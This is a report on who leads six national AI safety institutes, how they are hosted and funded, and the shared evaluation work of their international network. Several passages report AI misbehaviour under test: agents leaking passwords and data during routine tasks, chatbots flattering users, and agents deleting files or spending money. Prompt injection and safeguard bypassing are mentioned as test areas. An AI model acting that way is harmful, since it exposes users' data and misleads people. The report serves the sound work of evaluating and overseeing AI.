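# Who leads the AI safety institutes of Japan, Korea, Singapore, France, India and Australia

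## The six institutes, their heads and the network they share

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests AI systems for risks and advises the state about them. Its main work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a system can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a protected computer network, or whether it refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Korean as in English. The institutes' names vary by country. France's is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and Britain's has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Japan, Korea, Singapore, France and Australia each have an institute, and India is setting one up.

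Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes around that time. Japan followed in February 2024. In its 2025 slides, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) traced its founding to both the British summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to agree on principles for developers of advanced AI. In its newer slides, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) mentions only the Hiroshima process. At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, which led to an international network of institutes. By August, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, was arguing for an Indian institute. It expected the planned network's success to depend largely on whether institutes with such different structures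 could make their frameworks work together.

### Head, host agency and mandate

The head of an institute is the person responsible for its work, who is called the executive director in Japan, the director in Korea and the general manager in Australia. The host agency is the ministry, public agency or university that houses the institute and employs its staff or runs its secretariat. The mandate consists of the tasks and powers that a government has given the institute.

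The mandate of Korea's institute is to evaluate, rather than to advise or regulate. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, explained the limits of this role in an interview with Kim Dong-won for ZDNet Korea (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. The institute does not license or halt releases. It supplies evidence about risks, and companies and the government decide whether to launch a product or restrict one of its functions.

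Australia's institute is also meant to advise on changes to legislation and support regulators, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Unlike the European Commission, none of the six institutes is a regulator that makes and enforces rules. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the Commission as "in charge of the law" in a comparison of how governments divide policy from technical work.

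Kim Myung-joo, the head of Korea's institute, cannot ban a model, and cannot count on seeing one before its release because developers decide who gets access.

### Who holds the posts

| Country | Founded | Host agency | Head and title | Confirmed | Network member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Innovation Platform Agency (IPA) | Akiko Murakami, executive director | 1 July 2026 | Yes |
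| Korea | 27 November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Kim Myung-joo, director | 19 November 2026 | Yes |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Lam Kwok Yan, executive director | 2024 | Yes |
| France | 31 January 2025 | No single host | No director; two government bodies lead jointly | 10 February 2025 | Yes |
| India | Not formally constituted by 7 October 2026 | IndiaAI Mission | No head; Saurabh Vijay is chief executive of the host | 5 June 2026 | No |
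| Australia | Announced 25 November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Kate Conroy, general manager, AI governance | May 2026 | Yes |

Some rows are better supported than others. Korea's is the best supported, since Kim Myung-joo spoke as director in late November 2026, and Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* gives the end of the term as 11 November 2027. For Japan, the institute's own slides from July 2026 name Murakami. Singapore's row has the oldest date of any named head. Lam was running the Digital Trust Centre when the government designated it as the national institute in 2024, so the name is confirmed only as of that year.

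Sources differ on Conroy's title. According to ABC News (2026), two unnamed sources said that Conroy had started in May as the first general manager of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The department's spokesperson confirmed Conroy's appointment as "general manager, AI governance", with a team that was still working to establish the institute. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* also says Conroy leads the institute, but it relies on the ABC to describe the institute, so it adds little independent evidence. The table uses the department's title. Australia’s AI Safety Institute now describes itself on its own page, in the present tense, as part of the department.

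The lack of a named head for France's institute, INESIA, reflects how the government built it. INESIA joins four existing public bodies under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise. One of the four, the national metrology laboratory LNE (2025), described this structure at the inauguration.

India has a host for its institute, the IndiaAI Mission, but no institute in the full sense. The mission, the government's programme for developing AI, got a new chief executive and a new chief operating officer in June 2026, according to Webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that the new chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, told a trade congress in New Delhi on 7 October that the mission would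 add to its 13 safety projects "following the formal constitution" of the institute. It is much more likely that this formal step was still to come than that it had already happened. The quoted words could, at a stretch, mean either, but an opinion piece published six days earlier, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), was still calling for an institute.

### The network

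Representatives of ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) has four headings. Under research, members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced systems and share their findings. Under testing, they plan to work towards common practices, perhaps through joint exercises. Guidance covers shared ways of interpreting test results, and inclusion means bringing in countries at all levels of development. All four are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" and apply only "in line with our mandates", so the statement does not require any member to share test results.

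The ten, as Japan's institute listed them in July 2026, are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. They are the same ten that met in San Francisco. Several of them had no institute at the time, and the mission statement allows for this by speaking also of "government mandated offices". Korea's institute opened six days after the launch, France's ten weeks after, and Australia announced its own a full year later. Of the five members in the table, only Japan and Singapore had an institute on the founding day. (LNE dates France's entry to the creation of INESIA, which does not fit the founding list.)

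So the lack of a finished institute cannot by itself explain why India is missing from the network. India signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first summit, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, but was not a founding member. It still had not joined by July 2026, when the Japanese institute, the British institute and the network's first guidance document all listed the same ten members. India has had a role as host, since the members arranged to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In October, Shrivastava appealed for a place in talks between the United States and China over AI safety rules, which are separate from the network.

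The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives only a vague reason for the change, "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The trade press focused on the removal of the word "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

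Two of the largest members had already dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute had replaced it with "security", and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American aim in the network is to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The founding text had referred to minimising harm and to benefits for all humanity. The new name seems to be common ground between governments that no longer describe the network's purpose in the same way but still want comparable tests.

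Britain became coordinator at the same meeting and held the role through 2026. The role involves shaping the shared work and getting it written up. Neither Britain's announcement nor the later statements mention any authority over other members.

According to the Japanese institute, the members work together through directors' meetings, technical workshops and bilateral meetings. France's INESIA has no director, so it is less clear who attends directors' meetings for France than for Korea. The workshops are for specialists, and the network tends to hold them beside a large research conference, where the people it wants to consult already are. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting alongside NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and invited companies and technical organisations to discuss testing practice. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul beside another such conference, ICML,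 to show each other tools and compare problems in testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Some members also run tests together. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) covers one such exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. For a head like Kim Myung-joo, the practical benefit would be having evaluations done in Korea recognised abroad, so that companies need not repeat nearly the same test in each country.

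### What the members agree on

On 13 February 2026 the network published the results of the San Diego discussions. The version from UK AISI, the network's coordinator, is titled *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* and lists eight points of agreement and five open questions.

Much of the agreement concerns what evaluators should decide before they start. They should first define the purpose of a test, then decide whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in expected use, because the two require different prompts and settings. They should plan quality checks, such as reading transcripts, even when money is short. Results should include estimates of uncertainty, and test conditions should be realistic enough for the results to apply outside the test. Tests should also cover more than one language and culture, since safeguards that work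 in one may fail in another.

The other points are about reporting enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work, describing each evaluation separately, and presenting the main findings so that a policymaker can follow them.

Few experimental scientists would quarrel with any of this. The open questions are harder:

- whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to actual harm
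- what to measure first when money, people and time are limited
- how much to publish when a description of the method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and surrounding software, instead of the model alone

Neither list defines what result would make a model too dangerous to release. This fits the members' mandates, since most members could not act on such a threshold, but it means two institutes could follow all eight points, get the same score and give their governments opposite advice.

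In July the members turned part of the agreement into a manual, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, and it covers tests graded by software, often by another language model. The evaluator first writes down why the test is needed and defines exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then chooses an existing benchmark, checking that leading models have not all reached the top of its scale and that the answers are unlikely to have leaked into training data. After choosing the prompts, settings and scoring rules, the evaluator runs experiments to find out what the model can do, since a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak. The evaluator should also compare the automatic marks with human judgements on a representative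 sample.

The network's first manual is narrow in scope. It leaves out adversarial attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. A government worried about a dangerous model would most want help with these areas. The manual draws openly on existing guidance, above all a NIST document, which supports the American claim that the consensus resembles CAISI's own work.

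UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members have taken up open questions from the February list. Singapore's institute wrote on testing whole systems and proposed realistic test environments, graded by a mix of rules, language models and people. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help an attacker. For scarce resources, INESIA advised first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with a test that needs few resources. None of the three addressed risk models or report templates. The network's next shared guidance is due to focus on agents.

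## Japan and Korea: directors of distinct institutes

In Japan and Korea, a named director leads an institute with its own staff, though neither director is fully independent. Akiko Murakami runs the Japanese institute part-time, alongside a senior job at an insurance company, and follows policy set by a council of ministries. Kim Myung-joo runs the Korean institute, which is an affiliate of ETRI, a public research institute under the science ministry.

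### Murakami's path from IBM to Sompo

Murakami joined IBM Japan's Tokyo research laboratory in April 1999. According to Stanford HAI's *Akiko Murakami*, she researched natural language processing at IBM for 16 years, then spent five years as an architect on Watson, IBM's AI system. In April 2021 she moved to Sompo Japan, a large non-life insurer, to modernise its use of digital technology.

Murakami volunteered after the 2011 earthquake and then started a group that gives IT support to relief organisations. In Gakusei Shinbun's *Akiko Murakami, Executive Officer and General Manager* (2024), she told student reporters that a former IBM colleague at Sompo had asked for her help during the pandemic, and that the chance to help people hit by disasters convinced her to join.

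The government appointed Murakami when it founded the institute on 14 February 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024). She was then Sompo Japan's chief digital officer. She became its chief data officer that April, and a year later took on the same role for the whole group at Sompo Holdings. (Her own slides disagree about when she started at the institute. Murakami's deck of July 2025 has April 2024, while Murakami (2025), in *生成AIの社会的影響について*, has February. The Cabinet Office paper dates from that February, so it settles the matter.)

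She still holds both jobs. Murakami (2024) described the posts as concurrent in *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介*. In *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (23 October 2026), Akinai Kanehiro named her as the institute's director and described the post as part-time. This confirmation is more recent than the institute's July slides.

Murakami's jobs at Sompo Japan and as head of the institute could conflict. Sompo Japan is the kind of company that the institute's guides address, and in July 2025 she also chaired a planning group on the digital economy at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. But at a round table that the Japan Economic Foundation held for its magazine *Japan Spotlight* on 4 April 2024, the moderator treated the combination as a qualification and asked her about regulation from both standpoints. She answered first for companies and then as head of the institute, and both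 times she wanted guidelines that work like guardrails.

The institute is not a regulator, so a conflict of interest would do less harm there. It would matter more if the institute began to judge particular products, and it is moving in that direction. In her May 2026 talk, *主催者挨拶*, Murakami (2026) presented the institute as a neutral "public third-party body" that checks whether AI is safe and reliable, on a slide that also gave her Sompo title.

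### Who decides what in Japan

The Cabinet Office runs a council of all the ministries and organisations involved, and the council sets government policy on AI safety. Under the founding plan, it would meet two or three times a year. Below it, a steering committee chaired by Murakami decides on the institute's own projects and reports to the council. The committee's other members are division heads from the ministries and representatives of the partner organisations. AISI Japan's *AI safety is essential for future society* (2024) gives a monthly schedule for the committee's meetings. A secretariat inside the IPA, an agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, does the daily work.

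Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the police and the defence ministry. The health, agriculture and land ministries joined after the first months. The five organisations are the IPA itself, the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics (NII), and the national institutes for industrial technology (AIST) and communications technology (NICT). A partnership agreement has covered joint research and advice to the institute since August 2024.

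The Japan AI Safety Institute's July 2026 slides list three deputies: Satoshi Sekine, Kenji Hiramoto and Suguru Nishimura, who is also secretary general. Because the director is part-time, the deputies probably handle much of the daily management.

The arrangement gives the Japan AI Safety Institute wide reach across government but makes it slow. In its March 2026 status report, the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose layers of governance make it hard to respond "flexibly and promptly". Its participants work under different rules for handling information, and limits on civil-service pay make it hard to recruit specialists. In March it had about 30 staff, some part-time. The government's December 2025 AI plan called for roughly doubling that number, and in May Murakami gave a target of 60.

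### The Japanese institute's roles and guides

The institute has three roles. It supports the government by studying evaluation methods and standards, it gathers and shares knowledge among Japanese companies and researchers, and it works with its counterparts abroad. In June 2024 it described itself in its slides as "not an R&D organization", and its best-known products are guides for companies.

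The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* sets out what a developer or provider should check. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology* explains how to test a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The institute published the red-teaming guide in September 2024 and added a worked example in March 2025. The example follows a test of a system that looks up documents before answering, from the first risk scenarios to the final report.

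Companies still needed specialist knowledge to turn this advice into tests, so in September 2025 the institute released a free, open-source evaluation tool with datasets. Later guides cover data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. The *AI Guidelines for Business*, Japan's main voluntary code for companies, belongs to two ministries, but the institute helps run the group that updates it.

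The larger project now is JAI-Trust, a set of Japanese benchmarks for generative AI. Eight groups are each working on a different risk, such as bias, information leaks, attempts to bypass safeguards, and agents. Murakami described the benchmarks as the foundation for the institute's own evaluations.

Some of that evaluation has begun. According to Akinai, the institute tested how well models develop attack code and found the ability of openly downloadable models "limited". GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model, averaged 2.80 points out of 16, compared with 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The institute signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and with OpenAI in May 2026.

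### Murakami on guidelines and the fear of AI

Murakami's most consistent view is that avoiding AI is itself dangerous. At the 2024 round table she listed false news images, corporate liability for wrong output and fatal self-driving car accidents among the risks, and said the list was endless. But Japan's workforce is shrinking, and a company that holds back out of fear may fall behind competitors that do not. She argued that people fear most what they do not understand, so someone should explain the risks in terms non-specialists can follow. She ended her July 2025 slides by saying that the greatest risk of AI is being afraid of it and not using it.

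This shapes her view of law. Laws are enforced some time after they are made, and by then an inflexible rule may no longer fit the technology. According to JEF, she preferred guidelines that show the government's current thinking and that the government can update as the technology changes. She also wanted companies to pool what they know about foreign regulation, since tracking it separately wastes effort.

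Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it has no penalties. In her slides, Murakami describes it as writing a soft-law approach into hard law, and places it between the European Union's strict rules and American deregulation. So the law did not require her to change her position, and in May 2026 she still presented voluntary measures as the way to remove barriers to adopting AI.

The revised mission that Murakami presented in May, still under consideration, includes helping to prevent events that threaten lives, property or national security. She also distinguished safety from peace of mind. The international standard she cited defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, whereas peace of mind is subjective. The institute would therefore need to supply both technical means of safety and information that lets people use AI without worry.

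Her argument about fear is strongest for the ordinary business systems that the guides cover. It is weaker for a model that can help someone attack a power grid, because that danger doesn't grow when other people are cautious about using AI. The new mission and the plan to test frontier models for misuse suggest that the institute now takes this kind of risk more seriously than it did in its early guides.

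### Kim Myung-joo, from AI ethics to AI testing

Kim, also written Kim Myuhng-joo, was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University before leading the institute, and holds three computer science degrees from Seoul National University, according to MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024). Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* credits him with more than 30 years of work in security and digital ethics. He introduced the Seoul PACT, Korea's first declaration of AI ethics, which calls for publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. He also helped prepare the country's AI Basic Act.

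Asia Business Daily reported that the science ministry announced his appointment on 12 November 2024. Less than a year of his three-year term is left.

At the opening in Pangyo, near Seoul, later that month, Kim said the institute would help Korean companies reduce risks that hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body". The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) also reported that 24 companies, universities and institutes, including Naver and Kakao, had joined a consortium for research and evaluation. Kim had already talked with European officials about regulatory exemptions for Korean firms entering the European market. He now wants other countries to accept Korean test results, which is a more modest version of the same idea.

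In October 2025, after the American institute changed its name, Kim thought that the institutes more widely were turning from hypothetical threats posed by foundation models to malicious uses of AI (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He thought that cooperation in the network remained strong despite the changes in American policy, and he expected much more money for testing in 2026.

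### Private results, then partial publication

Korea's institute both supports companies and tests their products, and for its first year and a half it published very little. It tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but the list it released in May 2026 gave only the models' names and what the tests covered, as Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. The main exception was Kakao's model Kanana.

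People in the industry suspected that the institute did not want to expose a gap between the big foreign models and those from a government-led Korean programme. The silence led some to question what the institute was achieving.

In June 2026 Korea's institute changed course and published a detailed report, written with Singapore's institute, on how agents leak data. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C. Kim told Lee that the institute would publish future results as fully as possible unless the model's developer refused, and that it might withhold a model's name if asked. He could hardly have promised more, because he needs developers' goodwill to test unreleased models.

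Two of those developers signed memorandums that same week, OpenAI with the institute on 17 June and Anthropic with the science ministry a day later. Google DeepMind had signed with the ministry in April. The agreements cover shared testing methods, Korean-language evaluations and attacks on agents to find their weaknesses. They have not solved the problem of access, which Kim still named as a task ahead in November.

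### A third-party evaluator with six testers

Kim's ambitions for the institute grew during 2026. In a lecture on 9 September, he warned that chatbots flatter their users, which can endanger other people. *몇 명 죽어야 뉴스 나올까" 범죄 악용… 'AI의 그늘' 경계할때* (Yeon Ji-an, 2026) also reported his warning that trust would collapse once people could not tell real from fake, putting the whole country at risk.

Two weeks later he told Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, that Korea would volunteer if the United States and China needed a third country to test their AI. The two countries had begun to discuss AI safety, but neither is likely to let the other inspect its most important systems. He called this role for Korea a hope and a premature scenario, because Korea would first need advanced models and the skill to evaluate them. In August he had told the network's British coordinators that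 Korea would take an active part in the institutes' joint evaluations.

Five days after that interview, the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon released figures from the ministry and the institute. The institute's evaluation office had seven people. One of them dealt with law and standards, which left six to test models. They had five servers with the specialised chips that run AI, and two of those were rented. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, set these figures beside those of other countries:

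| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget in won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 technical evaluators | Not given | 8.9 billion |
| Japan | 31 | 60 this year, 200 in the long term | More than 80 billion |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion |
| United Kingdom | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Not given | About 121.6 billion |

The staff figures exaggerate the gap between Korea and Japan. Korea's six are the testers in one office, while Japan's 31 is close to its institute's own total for all staff, including planners and part-timers. The American figure is also uncertain, since the Japanese status report puts it at about 60. Korea's gap with Britain is real by any count, and the budgets differ widely.

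Lee Jeong-heon blamed part of the problem on the institute's place inside ETRI, which he said limits recruitment and independent evaluation. He wants to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute controls its own budget and appointments. Kim Myung-joo acknowledged that Britain was ahead and said Korea was building capacity to catch up.

In his interview of 19 November 2026 with Kim Dong-won, he described the institute's main achievement as the ability to look for risks before a service launches. He cited the safety evaluation of the government's programme for Korean foundation models, and checks at Kakao and the National Assembly before they deployed AI. The 42 tested models support this account, but the testing may have been limited in depth. If the team was no larger in 2025 than it is now, six people tested two or three models a month. That leaves little time for evaluating agents, which,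 as Kim himself pointed out, takes longer and requires repeated runs and more computing power.

He said the institute cannot do every evaluation, so specialised private companies should take on particular fields while it helps them reach international standards. He has asked the government for a shared test facility where Korean companies would use the equipment and tools. It would be cut off from outside networks so that a model under test cannot damage other systems. He is relying on diplomacy and new rules to get access to unreleased models.

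He also wants the institute to deal with harm after it happens. An agent that deletes files or spends money can hurt people who have never used AI, so he wants a person to approve such actions first and a log to be kept so that investigators can trace the cause of any harm. A public portal for reporting harm, which could open in early 2027, would give people information or refer them to the responsible authority. Since 12 November, 80 volunteers have been reporting errors and risks, and the institute checks their reports. The institute does not yet have enough staff for its existing duties, and these plans add to them.

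### The first Japan–Korea workshop

The two institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. A total of 30 researchers and engineers took part. Nishimura, the Japanese secretary general, opened the workshop and Hiramoto closed it. On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese side presented its trials with companies in fields such as healthcare and robotics.

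The second day covered testing. The Japanese staff explained JAI-Trust, and both sides discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures. Kim had announced joint research on this subject with Japan and Singapore in November 2024. The Korean staff then presented their work on attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text. That work may be useful to the Japanese institute, because the worked example in its red-teaming guide covers only text. As Akinai noted, the Japanese announcement mentions no signed agreement and no plan for further joint work.

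## Singapore and Australia: heads whose posts cover more than the institute

Lam Kwok Yan and Kate Conroy each lead an institute as part of a wider job. Lam runs a university research centre that Singapore's government later designated as its AI safety institute, and also has a management role at the university. Conroy is general manager for AI governance in Australia's industry department and still leads the air force's work on responsible AI.

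### The Digital Trust Centre and IMDA

The Digital Trust Centre opened at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) on 1 June 2022, more than a year before any government had an AI safety institute. Its job was to lead Singapore's research on "trust technologies", according to *Trust Tech* by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's media and technology agency. The term covers methods for sharing data without exposing private information and for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. IMDA and the National Research Foundation jointly fund the centre through a S$50 million grant that started in October 2022.

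In May 2024 the government designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute. The centre already had a host, money and staff, so Singapore did not need to build a new institute.

Singapore AISI describes IMDA as the institute's "overall government agency". IMDA develops baseline policy and represents the institute to other governments and their institutes. The centre leads the research, and the two share the technical work. Lam heads the research side but does not run IMDA.

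IMDA also has its own technical staff, who built Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models. The institute uses Moonshot in international exercises. IMDA's *From Labs to Policy* credits the first prototype to the team of Seok Min, a technical research lead who also speaks for the agency at security conferences such as Black Hat Asia.

### Lam's career in cybersecurity

Lam comes from information security. He earned a first-class degree at the University of London in 1987 and a doctorate at Cambridge in 1990, then taught in London and at the National University of Singapore. From 2002 to 2010 he was a professor at Tsinghua University in China. His research interests include distributed systems, biometric cryptography and quantum computing, according to *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), a biography on the website of SCAI, a Singapore government conference on AI.

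In 1997 he founded PrivyLink, which specialises in security technology for finance and homeland security. In 2018 he started TAU Express, which is closer to AI and grew out of a project with Singapore's Supreme Court on retrieving past cases.

From August 2020 Lam also worked part-time on secondment to INTERPOL, the international police organisation, as a consultant on cyber and new technology. That year he wrote a report for a Singapore ministry on uses of quantum computers in law enforcement.

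On 26 April 2025 SCAI listed him as executive director of both the Digital Trust Centre and the institute. He was also a professor of computing at NTU and its associate vice president for strategy and partnerships. Until that year he directed two other research centres, one on privacy technology and one on Singapore's "Smart Nation" programme.

### Four research areas

The Digital Trust Centre set four initial areas for the institute:

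- testing and evaluation
- safe model design, development and deployment
- content assurance
- governance and policy

In the centre's testing projects, researchers use one language model to write attacks on another, and they are developing automated ways to find a model's weaknesses. Its work on safer models includes filtering harmful output and "unlearning", which means removing something a model has already learned. Its content assurance work involves telling human work from machine output, for instance with hidden watermarks, and tracing harmful material to whoever made it. For governance, the institute supplies scientific evidence to policymakers.

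The institute has since added studies of AI's effects on people, such as emotional dependence on AI and the habit of leaving their thinking to it.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

Singapore has contributed to the international network mainly by leading joint tests, the largest of which concerned language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists participants from every one of the network's ten members except the United States.

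The participants used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two models whose weights anyone can download. Singapore ran both models on Moonshot in all ten languages, wrote the guide for human annotators and led the analysis. An AI model scored the answers, and human annotators then checked the scores. The report has separate chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tenth language was presumably English.

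The safety findings cover how well the safeguards worked, how good the models' refusals were, and how well the evaluators judged the answers. The first two depend on the third. If an AI judge misreads answers in Telugu, a model's safety score in Telugu means little, however many prompts were used.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls the exercise's methods rigorous but describes Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration". Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on them. Others picked the models and decided what to measure, Kenya never reran the tests, and the paper found no record that it could use the models directly. This assessment relies on published records, which may leave out informal influence, and the participants discussed the categories of harm together. Some central control is also hard to avoid, because results in ten languages are only comparable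 if everyone tests the same models in the same way. Still, the exercise left Kenya without a documented way to run such a test itself.

The same nine members took part in the network's third exercise, which tested agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the Singapore strand used two models as agents and two others as judges, across nine languages. Human annotators then assessed the agents' behaviour and could refer to the judges' verdicts. This saves time, but the verdicts may sway the annotators, which would make the judges look more accurate than they are. The participants treated the scores as secondary because their purpose was to learn how to test agents.

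### Agents that leak data without an attacker

The joint study with Korea, published in June 2026, has clearer results. Researchers had mostly looked at agents under attack, for example through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* argued that leaks during ordinary work had received less study. Earlier joint tests had shown that agents respond to plainly simulated scenarios, so the two institutes tried to make the data and tools more believable.

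They set agents 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, and looked for five kinds of failure. For example, an agent might not recognise that a password is sensitive or that a message's recipient is outside the company. Both institutes used the same scenarios, but each ran them on its own testing system.

The agents were better at completing tasks than at protecting data. In Korea's runs of two of its own scenarios, they completed 81.4% to 100% of the task correctly, while average safety scores ranged from 60.8% to 88.9%. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also reports a wider gap in one of Singapore's scenarios, where two models got the task fully right every time but were never fully safe.

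A company that checked only whether its agent had done the job would have passed both models. The gap appeared on two separate testing systems, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of either one. But twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often agents leak data in real offices.

Singapore has run smaller projects with Japan's institute on translating local safety benchmarks, and with Canada's on whether AI judges score consistently across languages.

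### Conroy's path from philosophy to the air force

Australia took part in the network's joint tests before its institute opened. The institute's first head, Kate Conroy, started work in May 2026. Cam Wilson reported the appointment for ABC News that month in *Philosopher and RAAF reservist Kate Conroy appointed*.

In July the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, publicly presented Conroy as the institute's leader. *S. Kate Conroy*, a speaker biography from the defence think tank ASPI, now gives her title as general manager of the institute. The department calls her "general manager, AI governance", which is probably her formal title and suggests that her post is somewhat broader than the institute.

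Conroy studied the history and philosophy of science in Melbourne and earned a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University in the United States, where she worked on knowledge, cognitive science and applied ethics. She held posts at two Queensland universities and was chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems. She later advised the Queensland government on AI safety and assurance. Assurance means checking that a system works as its owner claims and recording the evidence.

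She published her earlier work as S. Kate Devitt. *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, a profile from the school of government ANZSOG, gives Devitt as her birth name.

She was a lead contributor to the *National Framework for the Assurance of AI in Government*, which Australia adopted in 2024, and to Queensland's method for assessing the risks of AI projects. In February 2026 New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation adopted one of her conceptual models in its guidance on AI. In defence, she was lead author of the technical report *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* and led a project to build a toolkit for responsible military AI.

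Her 2022 paper examined how military AI affects the people who work with it. ABC News reported her warning that armed forces could "cook" personnel into "bad apples" by delegating more wartime decisions to machines. She has since helped introduce the air force's first AI system to run live on an aircraft, the Poseidon P-8A. She called the system "a helper, not a decider" because it presents data and feedback while the crew makes the decisions.

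Conroy's background differs from what at least one researcher had asked for. When the government announced the institute in November 2025, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, that it needed a leader focused on the safety of frontier AI and with "credibility in Silicon Valley". He wanted someone who could negotiate with AI companies for access to their models. Conroy has worked in ethics, assurance and government, so the institute depends more on her colleagues for experience with frontier models.

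### The Australian institute's goals, budget and first projects

The institute was running by July 2026, when Charlton described its staff and early work in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney. Some of the team had come from the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. Paul Salmon was about to start as research lead for safety science.

Australia's institute aims to analyse and test new AI models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to emerging risks, and shape AI development and international rules in the country's interests.

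The government's National AI Plan assigns the institute both "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer trained it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses the system. Conroy told the same forum that she intended to work on both, with attention to harms affecting the most marginalised people, according to Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*.

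Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years for all of this, or about A$7.5 million a year. (Weatherall, a law professor, gives the total as A$29.4 million.) By Weatherall's figures, Singapore's institute has about A$11 million a year, and Canada's has about A$50 million over five years. Britain allocated its institute around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who had welcomed the Australian institute, told ABC News that the challenge would be to give meaningful advice on that level of funding.

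The first two projects rely on partners. The institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, to study what happens when large numbers of agents interact. Charlton compared the problem to traffic, where a jam can form even when every driver obeys the rules. Similarly, an error or a malicious instruction could spread from one agent to the next without any company seeing the whole chain. The two institutes are writing a framework for describing such risks.

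CSIRO, the national science agency, leads the second project, which studies how people can oversee and verify very capable AI systems. The institute and its British partners support the work, and Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

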